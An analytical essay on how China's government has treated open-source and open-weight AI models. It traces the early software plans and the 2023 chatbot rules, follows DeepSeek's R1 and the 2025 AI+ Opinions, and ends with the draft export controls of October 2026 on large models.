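# China's Official Support for Open-Source AI Models After DeepSeek

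## Open models and Chinese policy before 2025

Since 2025 the Chinese government has promoted open-weight AI models, which anyone may download and run, as national policy. It promoted them most fully in August 2025, when the State Council, the central government headed by the premier, published its "AI+" Opinions on spreading AI through the economy, society and government. Chinese open-weight models were already famous by then. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, had released one called R1, and the American chip maker Nvidia then suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history.

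Chinese officials had encouraged open-source software for years before DeepSeek, and their caution in 2023 and 2024 concerned chatbots in general much more than open models. The usual account, that Beijing moved from caution to support, therefore fits the record only loosely.

### What "open" means

A language model's weights are the numbers, learned from large amounts of text, that determine its output for any given input. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights and closed if the developer keeps them private. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an app or a paid interface, and the developer can change it, reprice it or switch it off. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese models, uses "open" for models whose weights people may freely download, use and modify. Many specialists reserve "open source" for releases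 that also include the training data and the training code. Few developers release all three. Chinese officials use one word, 开源 (kaiyuan, "open source"), for both published code and published weights.

A hospital or a city office can run an open-weight model on its own machines, keep its data there and train the model further on local documents, all without paying the developer. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, users took to DeepSeek's models because they were free, adaptable, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs. A government that wants AI in every office soon will like that combination. It may also like that no foreign company can switch off a model already on a Chinese server, although the server and the next version of the model may still depend on foreigners.

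The same property has a drawback, because the developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them. If a model turns out to be useful to criminals, or to produce text on subjects that Chinese censors forbid, a regulator can order the developer to fix its own app. The order does not change the existing copies, and anyone with modest skill can train the safeguards out of them.

### Open source in the plans, 2012–2021

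*Made in China 2025*, the industrial strategy of May 2015, does not mention open source, according to Interconnected, a newsletter whose author once led the international expansion of GitHub, the American code-sharing site. In this author's history of Chinese open source, engineers did nearly all the work and the government became involved late. Officials were at times hostile. China's national firewall blocked GitHub for a while in 2013, and developers, who could not work without the site, protested loudly whenever anyone tried to disrupt it.

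Official interest in open source began earlier than that history implies, though its account of who did the work is persuasive. In 2012, a department of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates the technology industry, created a China Open Source Cloud League, according to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission site. The league later worked with Peking University on the Mulan licence, a Chinese open-source licence.

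In July 2017, the State Council made "open-source and open" one of the four basic principles of its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, intended to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the short passage on this principle, the planners called for "open-source sharing" and for joint work between companies and universities, but they wrote more about moving technology between military and civilian use than about open source (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Elsewhere they listed open-source software platforms for AI among the things the country should build. Meinhardt and colleagues trace Beijing's support for open-source AI back to at least this plan, which is fair if "AI" means tools. The planners were writing five years before ChatGPT and had in mind code, computing frameworks and shared platforms, not companies giving away expensive trained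 models.

American sanctions made the subject more urgent. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Huawei, the telecommunications company, and cut it off from American chips and from Google's version of Android. Huawei responded by building replacements and publishing much of the code. Interconnected describes how the company used one of them, the mobile operating system OpenHarmony, to seed the OpenAtom Foundation in 2020. OpenAtom was China's first home-grown open-source foundation with government backing. In August 2020 MIIT chose Gitee, a Chinese counterpart to GitHub, as its preferred code host. Developers complied by copying their projects to Gitee, but most of their work continued on GitHub.

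China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released its software plan for 2021–2025 on 30 November 2021, as Xinhua's *China releases development plan for software sector* (2021) reported. The Chinese text, *“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划*, describes open source as the dominant mode of innovation in software worldwide and sets a target for 2025 of two or three open-source communities with international influence and more than ten high-quality projects.

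The plan mentions open source more than 40 times. The often-repeated figure of 27, which goes back to a 2021 post by Interconnected, matches the count in the ministry's explanatory note, China Electronics News' *《“十四五”软件和信息技术服务业发展规划》解读* (2021). The note reports that nearly 90 percent of Chinese companies used open-source technology, but acknowledges that the domestic ecosystem was still at an early stage, with a weak grasp of the underlying technology and too little policy support.

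The motive was largely self-reliance. In *Software industry + Labor gap + Big data*, MERICS, a German institute that studies China, presented the plan as a way to reduce reliance on foreign technology. *国际开源发展经验及其对我国开源创新体系建设的启示*, by Long, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, similarly described a national open-source system as an important path to technological independence.

AI was a small part of this policy. MIIT named it as one of seven fields for open-source projects, alongside others such as blockchain and operating systems. In its entry on AI, the ministry backed algorithm libraries, toolkits and "open platforms" but did not mention releasing models. It also saw open code as a source of risk and asked for more security testing of it.

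### Rules for chatbots, 2023–2024

Chinese regulators moved quickly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. On 10 July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. These were the country's first binding rules on generative AI, and they took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng explain in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* that the duties fall on whoever offers a service to the public in China. Companies and universities that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt.

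A start-up that downloads Llama, an open-weight model family from the American company Meta, trains it further on Chinese text and opens a public chatbot becomes the provider under these rules. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires it to use data and foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) "that have lawful sources". The start-up is responsible for the chatbot's output as if it had produced the content itself, and must stop generating illegal content and remove it. If the service could sway public opinion, the start-up must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. A bank that offers the same model only to its own staff has none of these duties.

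The regulators therefore controlled the service and left model weights mostly unregulated. They had also softened their first draft after hearing from companies such as Baidu. According to Sun and Zeng, the revised version dropped the fines, required providers to take effective steps to improve their training data instead of requiring them to ensure its accuracy, and added articles encouraging innovation.

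One later rule did directly affect open models. On 29 February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published a technical document to accompany the Measures, translated by CSET as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It required a provider that built a public service on someone else's foundation model to make sure that the authorities had registered that model too. This was a serious obstacle for the start-up with the Llama chatbot, because someone would have had to register Llama as well as the chatbot itself. Read literally, the rule closed the Chinese public market to every foreign open model that had not gone through the Chinese system. The drafters left out the registration clause when the committee turned the document into a draft national standard, as Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy,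 noticed.

### The Llama briefing

On 13 March 2024, two weeks after TC260 published its document, Premier Li Qiang visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. According to a slide filmed by state television, Chinese AI had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency" because developers had built most domestic language models on Llama. The South China Morning Post's report on the broadcast included two more complaints from the presentation: Chinese chips came in dozens of incompatible families, which made training very large models "very unstable", and Chinese developers had the special problem of producing content that was both accurate and ideologically acceptable.

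Many later writers cite this briefing as proof of how dependent China was, though it may not have come from a neutral source. Mendoza (2024), in *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned*, credited the warning to the academy's researchers, but the broadcaster did not name an author, and the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI. This start-up develops its own models and told the newspaper that it had already built one with 100 billion parameters, so it had an obvious interest in telling the premier that its rivals relied on an American product. The dependence was still real, however. Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese laboratories started from Llama, which is probably a safer claim than "most".

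The briefing also shows how an open model can worry a government that benefits from it. Meta had allowed commercial use of Llama 2 since July 2023, and Chinese companies had saved a great deal of work by using it. Meta could not take Llama 2 back, but it could decline to publish a successor, or Washington could forbid it to. The obvious remedy was to build models in China, either closed or open, and nothing in the reports of the visit suggests that anyone asked the premier to choose between the two.

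Li was leaning toward growth in any case. Around the same time, he visited a Beijing technology zone and promised developers "a more relaxed environment". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Mendoza, interpreted this as a shift in emphasis from control to development. He attributed the shift to a weak economy and the fear of falling behind the United States.

### The scholars' draft laws

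Chinese legal scholars proposed more support for open source than regulators had offered. On 16 March 2024, a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law circulated a draft AI law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Article 19 called for the state to support open-source platforms, communities and projects. Under Article 90, the provider of a foundation model would share liability if it knew, or should have known, that a customer was using the model illegally and did nothing. Providers of open-source models would be exempt from this shared liability.

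Article 95 excluded "free and open-source AI" from the entire law, which made open-source developers' special exemption from one clause unnecessary. The drafters most likely meant to exempt people who publish a model but not those who build a business on it, since Article 90 leaves liability with whoever develops, provides or uses the derived system. But they did not define "free" or "open-source", so a company that published its weights under a restrictive licence could have argued that it qualified.

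A month later a second group, with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences among the hosts, presented version 2.0 of its own model law. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported that the new text added provisions on open-source AI, including a proposal to establish open-source communities with guidelines for companies. Both texts were proposals by academics. They are good evidence that respectable people in Beijing could argue for lenient treatment of open models in early 2024, but they show little about what the government intended.

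The Chinese government had long approved of open-source software, and its strict rules of 2023 applied to public chatbots whatever their licence, so these documents do not show a government that feared open models and then changed its mind. Beijing had also promoted open-source AI to other countries before 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues count the Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 among the texts that did so. But neither the 2017 plan nor the 2021 plan singled out open AI models as something for Chinese companies to produce. Explicit promotion at home was new, and it came after companies had shown what such models could do.

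### Qwen, V3 and R1

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, had been developing its Qwen models since April 2023. It released Qwen 2.5 in a range of sizes on 19 September 2024. The licence terms varied, and according to Meinhardt and colleagues, the versions with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters were limited to research.

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. A hedge fund had financed the company, which seems to have had little or no direct state support. V3 brought the company wide attention among AI developers, but the model's licence still restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use.

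DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use, modification and resale. R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem step by step before answering, and DeepSeek let users see those steps. The newsletter Interconnected considers the manner of the release more remarkable than the model's low cost, which it regards as debatable. DeepSeek had followed the habits of good open-source projects, which Chinese programmers had spent two decades learning. Alibaba loosened its terms three months later, when it released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, a similarly permissive licence.

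DeepSeek also published a set of smaller models, much cheaper to run, that it had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. It built some on Llama 3 and the others on Qwen 2.5.

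## What official documents and speeches say, 2025–2026

Chinese officials began publicly praising DeepSeek's openness about six weeks after R1 came out. Nearly six months later, the government made support for open models a written policy. The policy encourages companies, universities and local officials to support open models but does not require any of them to release one.

### Praise first, policy later

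China's parliament, the National People's Congress, held a press conference on 4 March 2025, the day before its annual session opened. A journalist asked its spokesman, Lou Qinjian, about many people's admiration for Chinese AI and some governments' security worries. Lou replied that DeepSeek had helped spread AI around the world by sticking to open source, according to Global Times' *Rise of DeepSeek, other companies demonstrates innovation and inclusivity* (2025). He drew a comparison with mobile phones, saying that the Symbian operating system had dominated the market and then declined because its development was closed, while Android and ARM had prospered through open-source collaboration. Lou was clearly arguing that openness wins markets, though the comparison is loose because ARM licenses its chip designs for a fee.

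Lou also cautioned that AI undeniably brought unknown risks and said the government took both development and risk prevention seriously, according to *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025). Neither newspaper reports him connecting those risks to the open release of models.

The next day Premier Li Qiang presented the government's programme for the year without mentioning open source. His *Report on the Work of the Government* (2025) promises support for "the extensive application of large-scale AI models" and then lists smart cars, AI phones and robots. The omission may only reflect timing, because officials draft these reports over several months and R1 was only six weeks old when Li spoke in March 2025. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that DeepSeek changed policy immediately.

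In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi Jinping, China's leader, told its members to be self-reliant and to improve domestic chips and software, according to a state media summary translated by CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). He also asked for new AI laws and better monitoring of risks.

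Premier Li began mentioning open source in his own speeches that summer. On 26 July, the day China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He stressed both governance and open-source development, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*, and announced a new Chinese-led body for international cooperation on AI. He was addressing a largely foreign audience, and the instructions for China itself came a month later.

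### Inside the AI+ Opinions

The central text is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (the AI+ Opinions). The council dated it 21 August 2025, published it on 26 August and addressed it to every provincial government and ministry. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the work. The council wants AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Each field has its own item, and eight more items cover the support that all six need, such as data, computing power and talent. Item 11, one of these eight, covers open source.

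In the first of Item 11's four sentences, the council backed open-source AI communities and called for "the gathering together and openness of models, tools, and datasets". The 2021 software plan covered algorithm libraries and toolkits, while the council now included trained models in what it wanted people to share.

The second sentence contains the most practical measure. The council wants a system for evaluating and rewarding contributions to open-source AI, and it encourages universities to count such contributions towards students' course credits and the recognition of staff achievements. A student could then earn credit for cleaning up a public dataset, and a lecturer who maintained a popular model could cite the work in an appraisal. This would help because maintaining open-source projects takes a lot of time and universities more readily reward papers. But since the council only encourages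 the practice, each university decides whether to adopt it and how much a contribution is worth.

The rest of the item is vaguer. It says that companies, universities and research institutes should explore "inclusive and efficient" ways of applying open source, and that China should build an open-source ecosystem that is "open to the world", with internationally influential projects and development tools.

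The council was far more specific about adoption than about open source. It wants new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It did not define what these percentages are shares of, but officials can at least be asked about the targets. The document sets no target of any kind for open source and gives it no budget, although the numerical targets in the 2021 software plan offered a precedent.

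The document also leaves plenty of room for closed models. Item 10 promotes "Model as a Service", in which customers pay for access to a model running on someone else's computers, and calls for stronger protection of intellectual property. This arrangement is equally suited to companies that release their models' weights and companies that keep them private. Item 13 promises more public funding for AI and a bigger role for government procurement, without any preference for open models in either.

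Outside item 11, the strongest language on open source is in the item on global cooperation, where the council tells officials to treat AI as an "international public good", push for AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible", and help poorer countries build up their own AI.

### The same line in 2026

Eight agencies led by the industry ministry turned the Opinions into a plan for factories, dated 25 December 2025 and posted on 7 January 2026. The goals for 2027 in MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) include 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical uses for others to copy. They also include a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, which, unlike the other goals listed here, can't be checked by counting.

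The ministry was more specific about open source, though, than the State Council had been. It asked for open projects covering models, datasets and agents, and for new licences suited to AI. It hopes these licences will help create a new "rules-based order" for open-source AI, so it wants Chinese institutions to supply models and also write some of the terms for sharing them. It also plans developer conferences and campus tours to promote open-source culture.

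In March 2026, Premier Li told parliament in his *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026) that Chinese models had "spearheaded the development of the global open-source AI ecosystem". The claim comes last in a list of the year's technical successes, just after a new aircraft carrier. The Chinese text carried by the National Bureau of Statistics (2026) says more bluntly that domestic large models lead the global open-source ecosystem. Li also promised to "support the development of open-source AI communities" in the year ahead, a line Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute quotes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026).

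The Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 came out the same month. By Chorzempa's count, it mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, mentions the plan's support for open-source ecosystems. The longer phrases these specialists quote are about other subjects, especially computing power and "self-reliant, controllable" technology.

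Xi spoke on 17 July 2026, the first time he had attended the Shanghai conference in person. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), endorses open source in part of one sentence, where he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". The phrase "open source and openness" (开源开放) goes back to the 2017 AI plan, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 had a very similar line, as Sheehan (2026) points out in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*.

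| Date | Text | On open source | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | Parliament spokesman's press conference | Praise for DeepSeek's approach | None |
| 5 March 2025 | Government Work Report | No mention | Sets ministries' tasks for the year |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, with the premier's speech | The premier stressed open-source development | Diplomatic proposal |
| 26 August 2025 | AI+ Opinions | Support for communities and shared models; credit for contributors | Instruction to provinces and ministries; no duty to release models |
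| 7 January 2026 | "AI + Manufacturing" opinions | "Globally leading" ecosystem by 2027; new licences | Joint instruction from eight agencies |
| 5 March 2026 | Government Work Report | Chinese models lead; support for communities | Sets ministries' tasks for the year |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | General support | Guides policy to 2030 |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's Shanghai speech | "Encourage open source" | No legal force, great political weight |

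None of these is a law. A company that ignores item 11 has broken no rule, unlike a provider that ignores the 2023 chatbot rules.

### The reasons officials gave

Officials were most explicit about foreign policy. The State Council linked open technology to the "public good" and help for poorer countries in a single paragraph. Lou had made a similar case in March 2025, when he said innovation should not become a game for rich countries and the wealthy. The practical offer is more limited. In Shanghai, Xi called China a provider of "international public goods" in AI and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not promise them any models, and a ministry in Kenya could run Qwen because Alibaba chose to publish the weights.

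Officials also said that sharing helps innovation. Xi mentioned open source under the heading of innovation-driven development, and item 11 covers pooling models, tools and data and rewarding contributors. They did not explain how sharing helps, but a laboratory that starts from a published model saves work, as DeepSeek did with its smaller models.

Official documents partly state that support for open source is meant to speed up AI adoption at home. MIIT wants cloud companies, the firms that install AI for manufacturers and open-source communities to work together so that open projects reach industry. For the rest of the economy, the link has to be inferred from the AI+ Opinions, in which the State Council set out to spread AI everywhere and listed open source among the means. That inference seems safe, given the practical advantages of open models and the 70 percent target.

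Of the reasons for supporting open source, self-reliance requires the most inference, though outsiders might expect to find it first. Xi stressed it to the Politburo, and DigiChina's contributors found it throughout the new Five-Year Plan, but the AI+ Opinions cover chips in item 9 and open source in item 11 without connecting them. The case for a connection rests on the dependence on Llama that the premier heard about in 2024, which Chinese open models would reduce. Self-reliance alone would not lead a government to want an ecosystem "open to the world", since a purely defensive policy could have kept the models inside China, and publishing weights gives them to American competitors as well.

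### The cautious passages

Every major text that promotes open source also addresses security. In item 14 of the AI+ Opinions, the State Council asks for protection of models, data, infrastructure and applications, and lists hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias among the risks. It also wants systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, with management as strict as the type and level of risk require. Item 13 calls for new legislation and improvements to the existing system of security assessments and filings.

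The council wrote these passages about AI in general and did not single out open-weight models. Emergency measures would be hard to apply to such models because developers cannot recall published weights, a difficulty the council did not address. Sheehan notes that China's first technical document on emergency response dealt mainly with risks from content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering with models, so the term may not refer to preparing for a dangerous model already in circulation.

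In the "AI + Manufacturing" opinions, MIIT and its partners asked for deepfake detection, protection of training data, and guidelines on how companies should report and share information about AI risks.

The national standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and revised in 2025, describes the risks in more detail. It is guidance and carries no penalties. The passage Sheehan quotes from the revised version covers flaws in models and their training data, problems that arise when people build AI into networks and services, and deliberate misuse, which it says could lead to "even catastrophic risks". When a model is released openly, its flaws can pass into every derivative built from it, and misuse is harder to stop.

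Xi spoke more warily about AI in the summer of 2026. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", according to Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026). In Shanghai nine days later, he followed the point that included open source with a second, that AI must be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. Near the end he added that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

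Sheehan explains that Chinese officials used "controllable" (可控) in the 2010s to mean the state's control over its own technology, and that since the early 2020s they have also used it to mean human control over AI systems. A Chinese open-weight model on a Chinese server is very controllable in the older sense, but less controllable than a closed one in the newer sense. An official could therefore quote Xi to argue for or against restricting releases.

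China had paired openness with control before 2026. The 2023 rules on generative AI committed the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", as Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reminds readers who took Xi's line on open source as the whole message. In the same second point, Xi also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI. He clearly had American export controls in mind, and the complaint became awkward once Beijing began drafting export controls of its own.

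### Permission without a promise

Official wording still has practical effects in China. Sheehan observes that people throughout the system will use Xi's phrases for their own ends, because a link to the leader's words helps in regulatory disputes and large grant applications. A provincial official who wants to fund an open-source community can now cite item 11, and a university president who wants to reward programmers has the State Council's approval. In that sense, the texts are good evidence of what Beijing considers respectable and worth encouraging.

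These documents and speeches are much weaker evidence of spending. MIIT points to existing funding channels and a national AI investment fund for its factory programme, but sets none of the money aside for open source. Ben Murphy, who edits translations of Chinese policy at Georgetown University, describes the new Five-Year Plan in the DigiChina forum as having many aspirations but few specifics, and the same is true of item 11.

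Motives are even harder to infer from such documents, because Lou and Xi were speaking largely to foreigners and had good reason to present openness as generosity. The texts also do not require companies to keep releasing open models. Chorzempa notes in the same forum that nothing in the plan stops a laboratory such as Alibaba from keeping more of its models closed.

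## What the state did: adoption, funding and controls

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang was collecting comments on his draft Government Work Report. Few start-ups receive such an invitation. Liang's probably came because of V3, released less than four weeks earlier, since almost nobody had tried R1 yet. The report Li delivered in March still left out open source.

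### A private company on public foundations

Liang had co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek, and the fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before Washington restricted their sale to China in October 2022. Direct state money seems to have played little or no part before R1. According to *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), China's leaders were "seemingly surprised" by their own developers' success and responded by inviting AI pioneers to high-level party meetings. Officials embraced R1 after the company had chosen to publish its weights and the model had succeeded, which suggests that it was not a state project.

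The state had still paid for much of what Liang relied on. DeepSeek recruited mainly from Chinese universities, nearly all of them public. Singer and Sheehan describe a large system of government venture funds, with an average of 238 new ones a year between 2013 and 2018, which the 2017 AI plan redirected towards AI. Cities competed to become AI hubs by building research parks and subsidising companies and skilled staff. Censorship kept most of the big Western competitors out of the home market. Chinese companies that kept their models closed benefited equally from this help, so it can't explain why DeepSeek gave its model away.

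The account of DeepSeek as a company funded by a hedge fund may also be going out of date. Rong (荣, 2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews, that DeepSeek's latest funding round had grown to 100 billion yuan by October 2026.

### Free weights for poor provinces

Government offices took up DeepSeek's models quickly. The three state-owned telecom operators put them on their cloud services in February 2025, and by March at least 72 local government agencies had reported using them. Singer and Sheehan note that the leadership was encouraging local governments to deploy AI faster, so officials had good reason to announce that they were using the models. The figure of 72 counts these announcements and does not show how many civil servants were still using the software a month later.

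The attraction was partly financial. Singer and Sheehan recall that during the downturn after 2022, some local governments were so deep in debt that they could not pay salaries, and that private venture capital stayed mostly in the coastal regions. An inland province in that position could not realistically train its own large model, which takes thousands of scarce chips and engineers who can earn far more in Hangzhou. It could, however, run R1, or one of DeepSeek's smaller models for simpler jobs, on a few servers to answer residents' questions. It still had to pay for the servers, electricity and maintenance, but it avoided the largest cost, which was training the model.

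Local subsidies have gone largely to computing and to the use of AI. In December 2024, Shenzhen announced vouchers worth up to 500 million yuan a year to help companies train models. Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, had earlier offered computing vouchers worth up to 250 million yuan a year. Although these schemes are good evidence that cities will subsidize AI, they are weak evidence that cities will subsidize openness, because both predate R1 and developers of closed models can also use such vouchers.

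### Holding on to people and companies

Signs of control appeared within weeks of the praise. In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported, citing unnamed people, that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, links to a later report that China had extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms.

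If these reports are right, the state was guarding DeepSeek's staff and ownership while anyone could download the company's model weights. There is some logic in that, because Beijing could not have recalled R1, but the people who would build its successor were still in China.

Rong describes the case of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, where the evidence is much stronger because the state acted in public. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. In April 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal. New national rules on overseas investment took effect on 1 July, and in August Manus declared itself independent again. The dispute was over who would own technology developed in China, and Manus was not known for open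 models, so the case provides little evidence of Beijing's attitude to published weights.

### The talks of summer 2026

The first serious sign that controls might extend to the models themselves came on 8 July 2026, in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Citing three unnamed people, it said commerce ministry officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai. Two of the people said the talks covered both closed models and "more open versions". Two also said that officials had not settled the scope and that any limits might apply only to future models. The ministry, the planning agency and the three companies did not answer questions.

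The most dramatic details came from a single source, who said officials had discussed treating any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology as an offence under the national security law and had raised the possibility of restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Reuters could not learn how limits on access would work, but pointed to a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced technology and, for the most sensitive frontier models, a ban on public release or restriction to domestic use.

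Two weeks later the Financial Times reported similar talks, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). The two newspapers may have spoken to the same people, but later statements on the record confirmed that the consultations took place. In October the commerce ministry's spokesperson said that officials had listened to major companies before publishing their proposal. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, dated the start of drafting to the first half of 2026 and named two lawyers who had taken part in the discussions. The claims about the national security offence and the funding limits still depend on one anonymous source.

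Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers at the Dacheng firm in Beijing, said the drafters had kept adjusting the AI entries over several months and accepted many of the companies' suggestions. Companies had also persuaded regulators to soften the chatbot rules in 2023.

### The October proposal, step by step

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), for comment until 15 November. They proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries had published only a draft, although Fortune ran an Associated Press story titled *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power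 exports* (2026).

A company with a new model has to first consider what data it was trained on. The draft bans the export of models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the data most important to national security, and requires a licence for models trained on "important data", the category below it. The model's size makes no difference here, according to Yuyuan Tantian.

Next comes the model's power. According to Rong, the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

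- its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or weights;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Neither Rong nor Yuyuan Tantian explains whose ranking would count, and positions on such lists can change in a week. The computing threshold is easier to apply and has an American precedent. In January 2025 the Biden administration used the same figure in a rule that controlled the export of closed models' weights but exempted open models.

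Chan (2026) points out in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft names no models. Reporters soon identified models that would qualify. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters. Rong adds Baidu's closed model ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but qualifies through its ranking.

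The company must then check whether the technology has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, because the ministries exempt any that has. DeepSeek had published the full weights of V4-Pro under the MIT licence, so Rong concludes that the controls will not affect that model in practice, and says the same of the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. The exemption does not cover ERNIE 5.0.

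For a restricted model that is not yet public, whether export controls apply depends on how foreign customers get access to it. The ministry's spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology itself moved from China to a foreign country. If a customer in Brazil sends questions to a model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), the weights stay on the developer's machines, but installing the model on the customer's own servers transfers the weights too.

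| How the model reaches foreigners | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights already published | Exempt |
| New open release of a restricted model | Automatic licence |
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Light version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may apply |
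| Restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Model trained on "core data" | Export of its core technology banned |

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same reading of the rules for open releases. The ministry says the automatic licence "basically" allows a company to export as soon as it files. Oddly, a developer would therefore need less permission to release a restricted model to the whole world than to install it privately for one foreign bank.

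That treatment is the best evidence so far that officials' support for openness affects their decisions. While writing rules to keep valuable technology in China, they made it easy to carry out the kind of export that they can never reverse. Xinhua reported that the ministry did this to support an open-source AI ecosystem. The ministry also promised further help with exports needed for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, the international body that China has promoted.

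The draft is also narrower than the July reports suggested, since it does not restrict online access. Officials may have dropped that idea after hearing from the companies, or it may only have been one of several options.

Although the licence would be automatic, a Chinese laboratory would have to file for it before publishing a large model. Before the proposal, laboratories needed no export paperwork of this kind. The draft would also give the government a procedure it could tighten later. The spokesperson said that the ministries would keep adjusting the catalogue, though the example given was the removal of outdated technologies.

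The reasons officials gave for the controls are hard to reconcile with the lenient treatment of open releases. The spokesperson warned that "non-state actors" might obtain AI that writes and alters malicious code, and the draft bans exporting that technology outright. But a powerful general model can also write malicious code, and anyone can download it once it is public. According to the July report, Chinese officials were deeply worried about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is very good at finding software flaws. If a Chinese open-weight model had similar skills, officials would have to choose between supporting its open release and keeping those skills from non-state actors, and the draft does not say clearly how they would choose.

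### What DeepSeek and MiniMax registered

The ministries introduced a registration requirement without waiting for comments. From 16 October, a company must register on a commerce ministry website before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes into foreign control. The ministry may require registration in other cases too. The company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, destination country, purpose and expected price. The requirement also applies to exports already under way. The form suits a sale to a known buyer much better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price.

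On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, had registered and had then completed open releases and licensing for overseas use. It gave no source and did not name the models. It was trying to rebut rumours that China was about to block AI exports, so it had a reason to report that two well-known companies had completed the process in six days.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), on ChinaTechNews, refers to China's "new approval" for the two companies' models. That phrase is too strong, because the announcement requires a company to register but does not mention waiting for permission, and foreigners had already been using DeepSeek's models for almost two years. If the account is accurate, registration delayed these two releases very little. These releases don't show what would happen to a model that officials feared.

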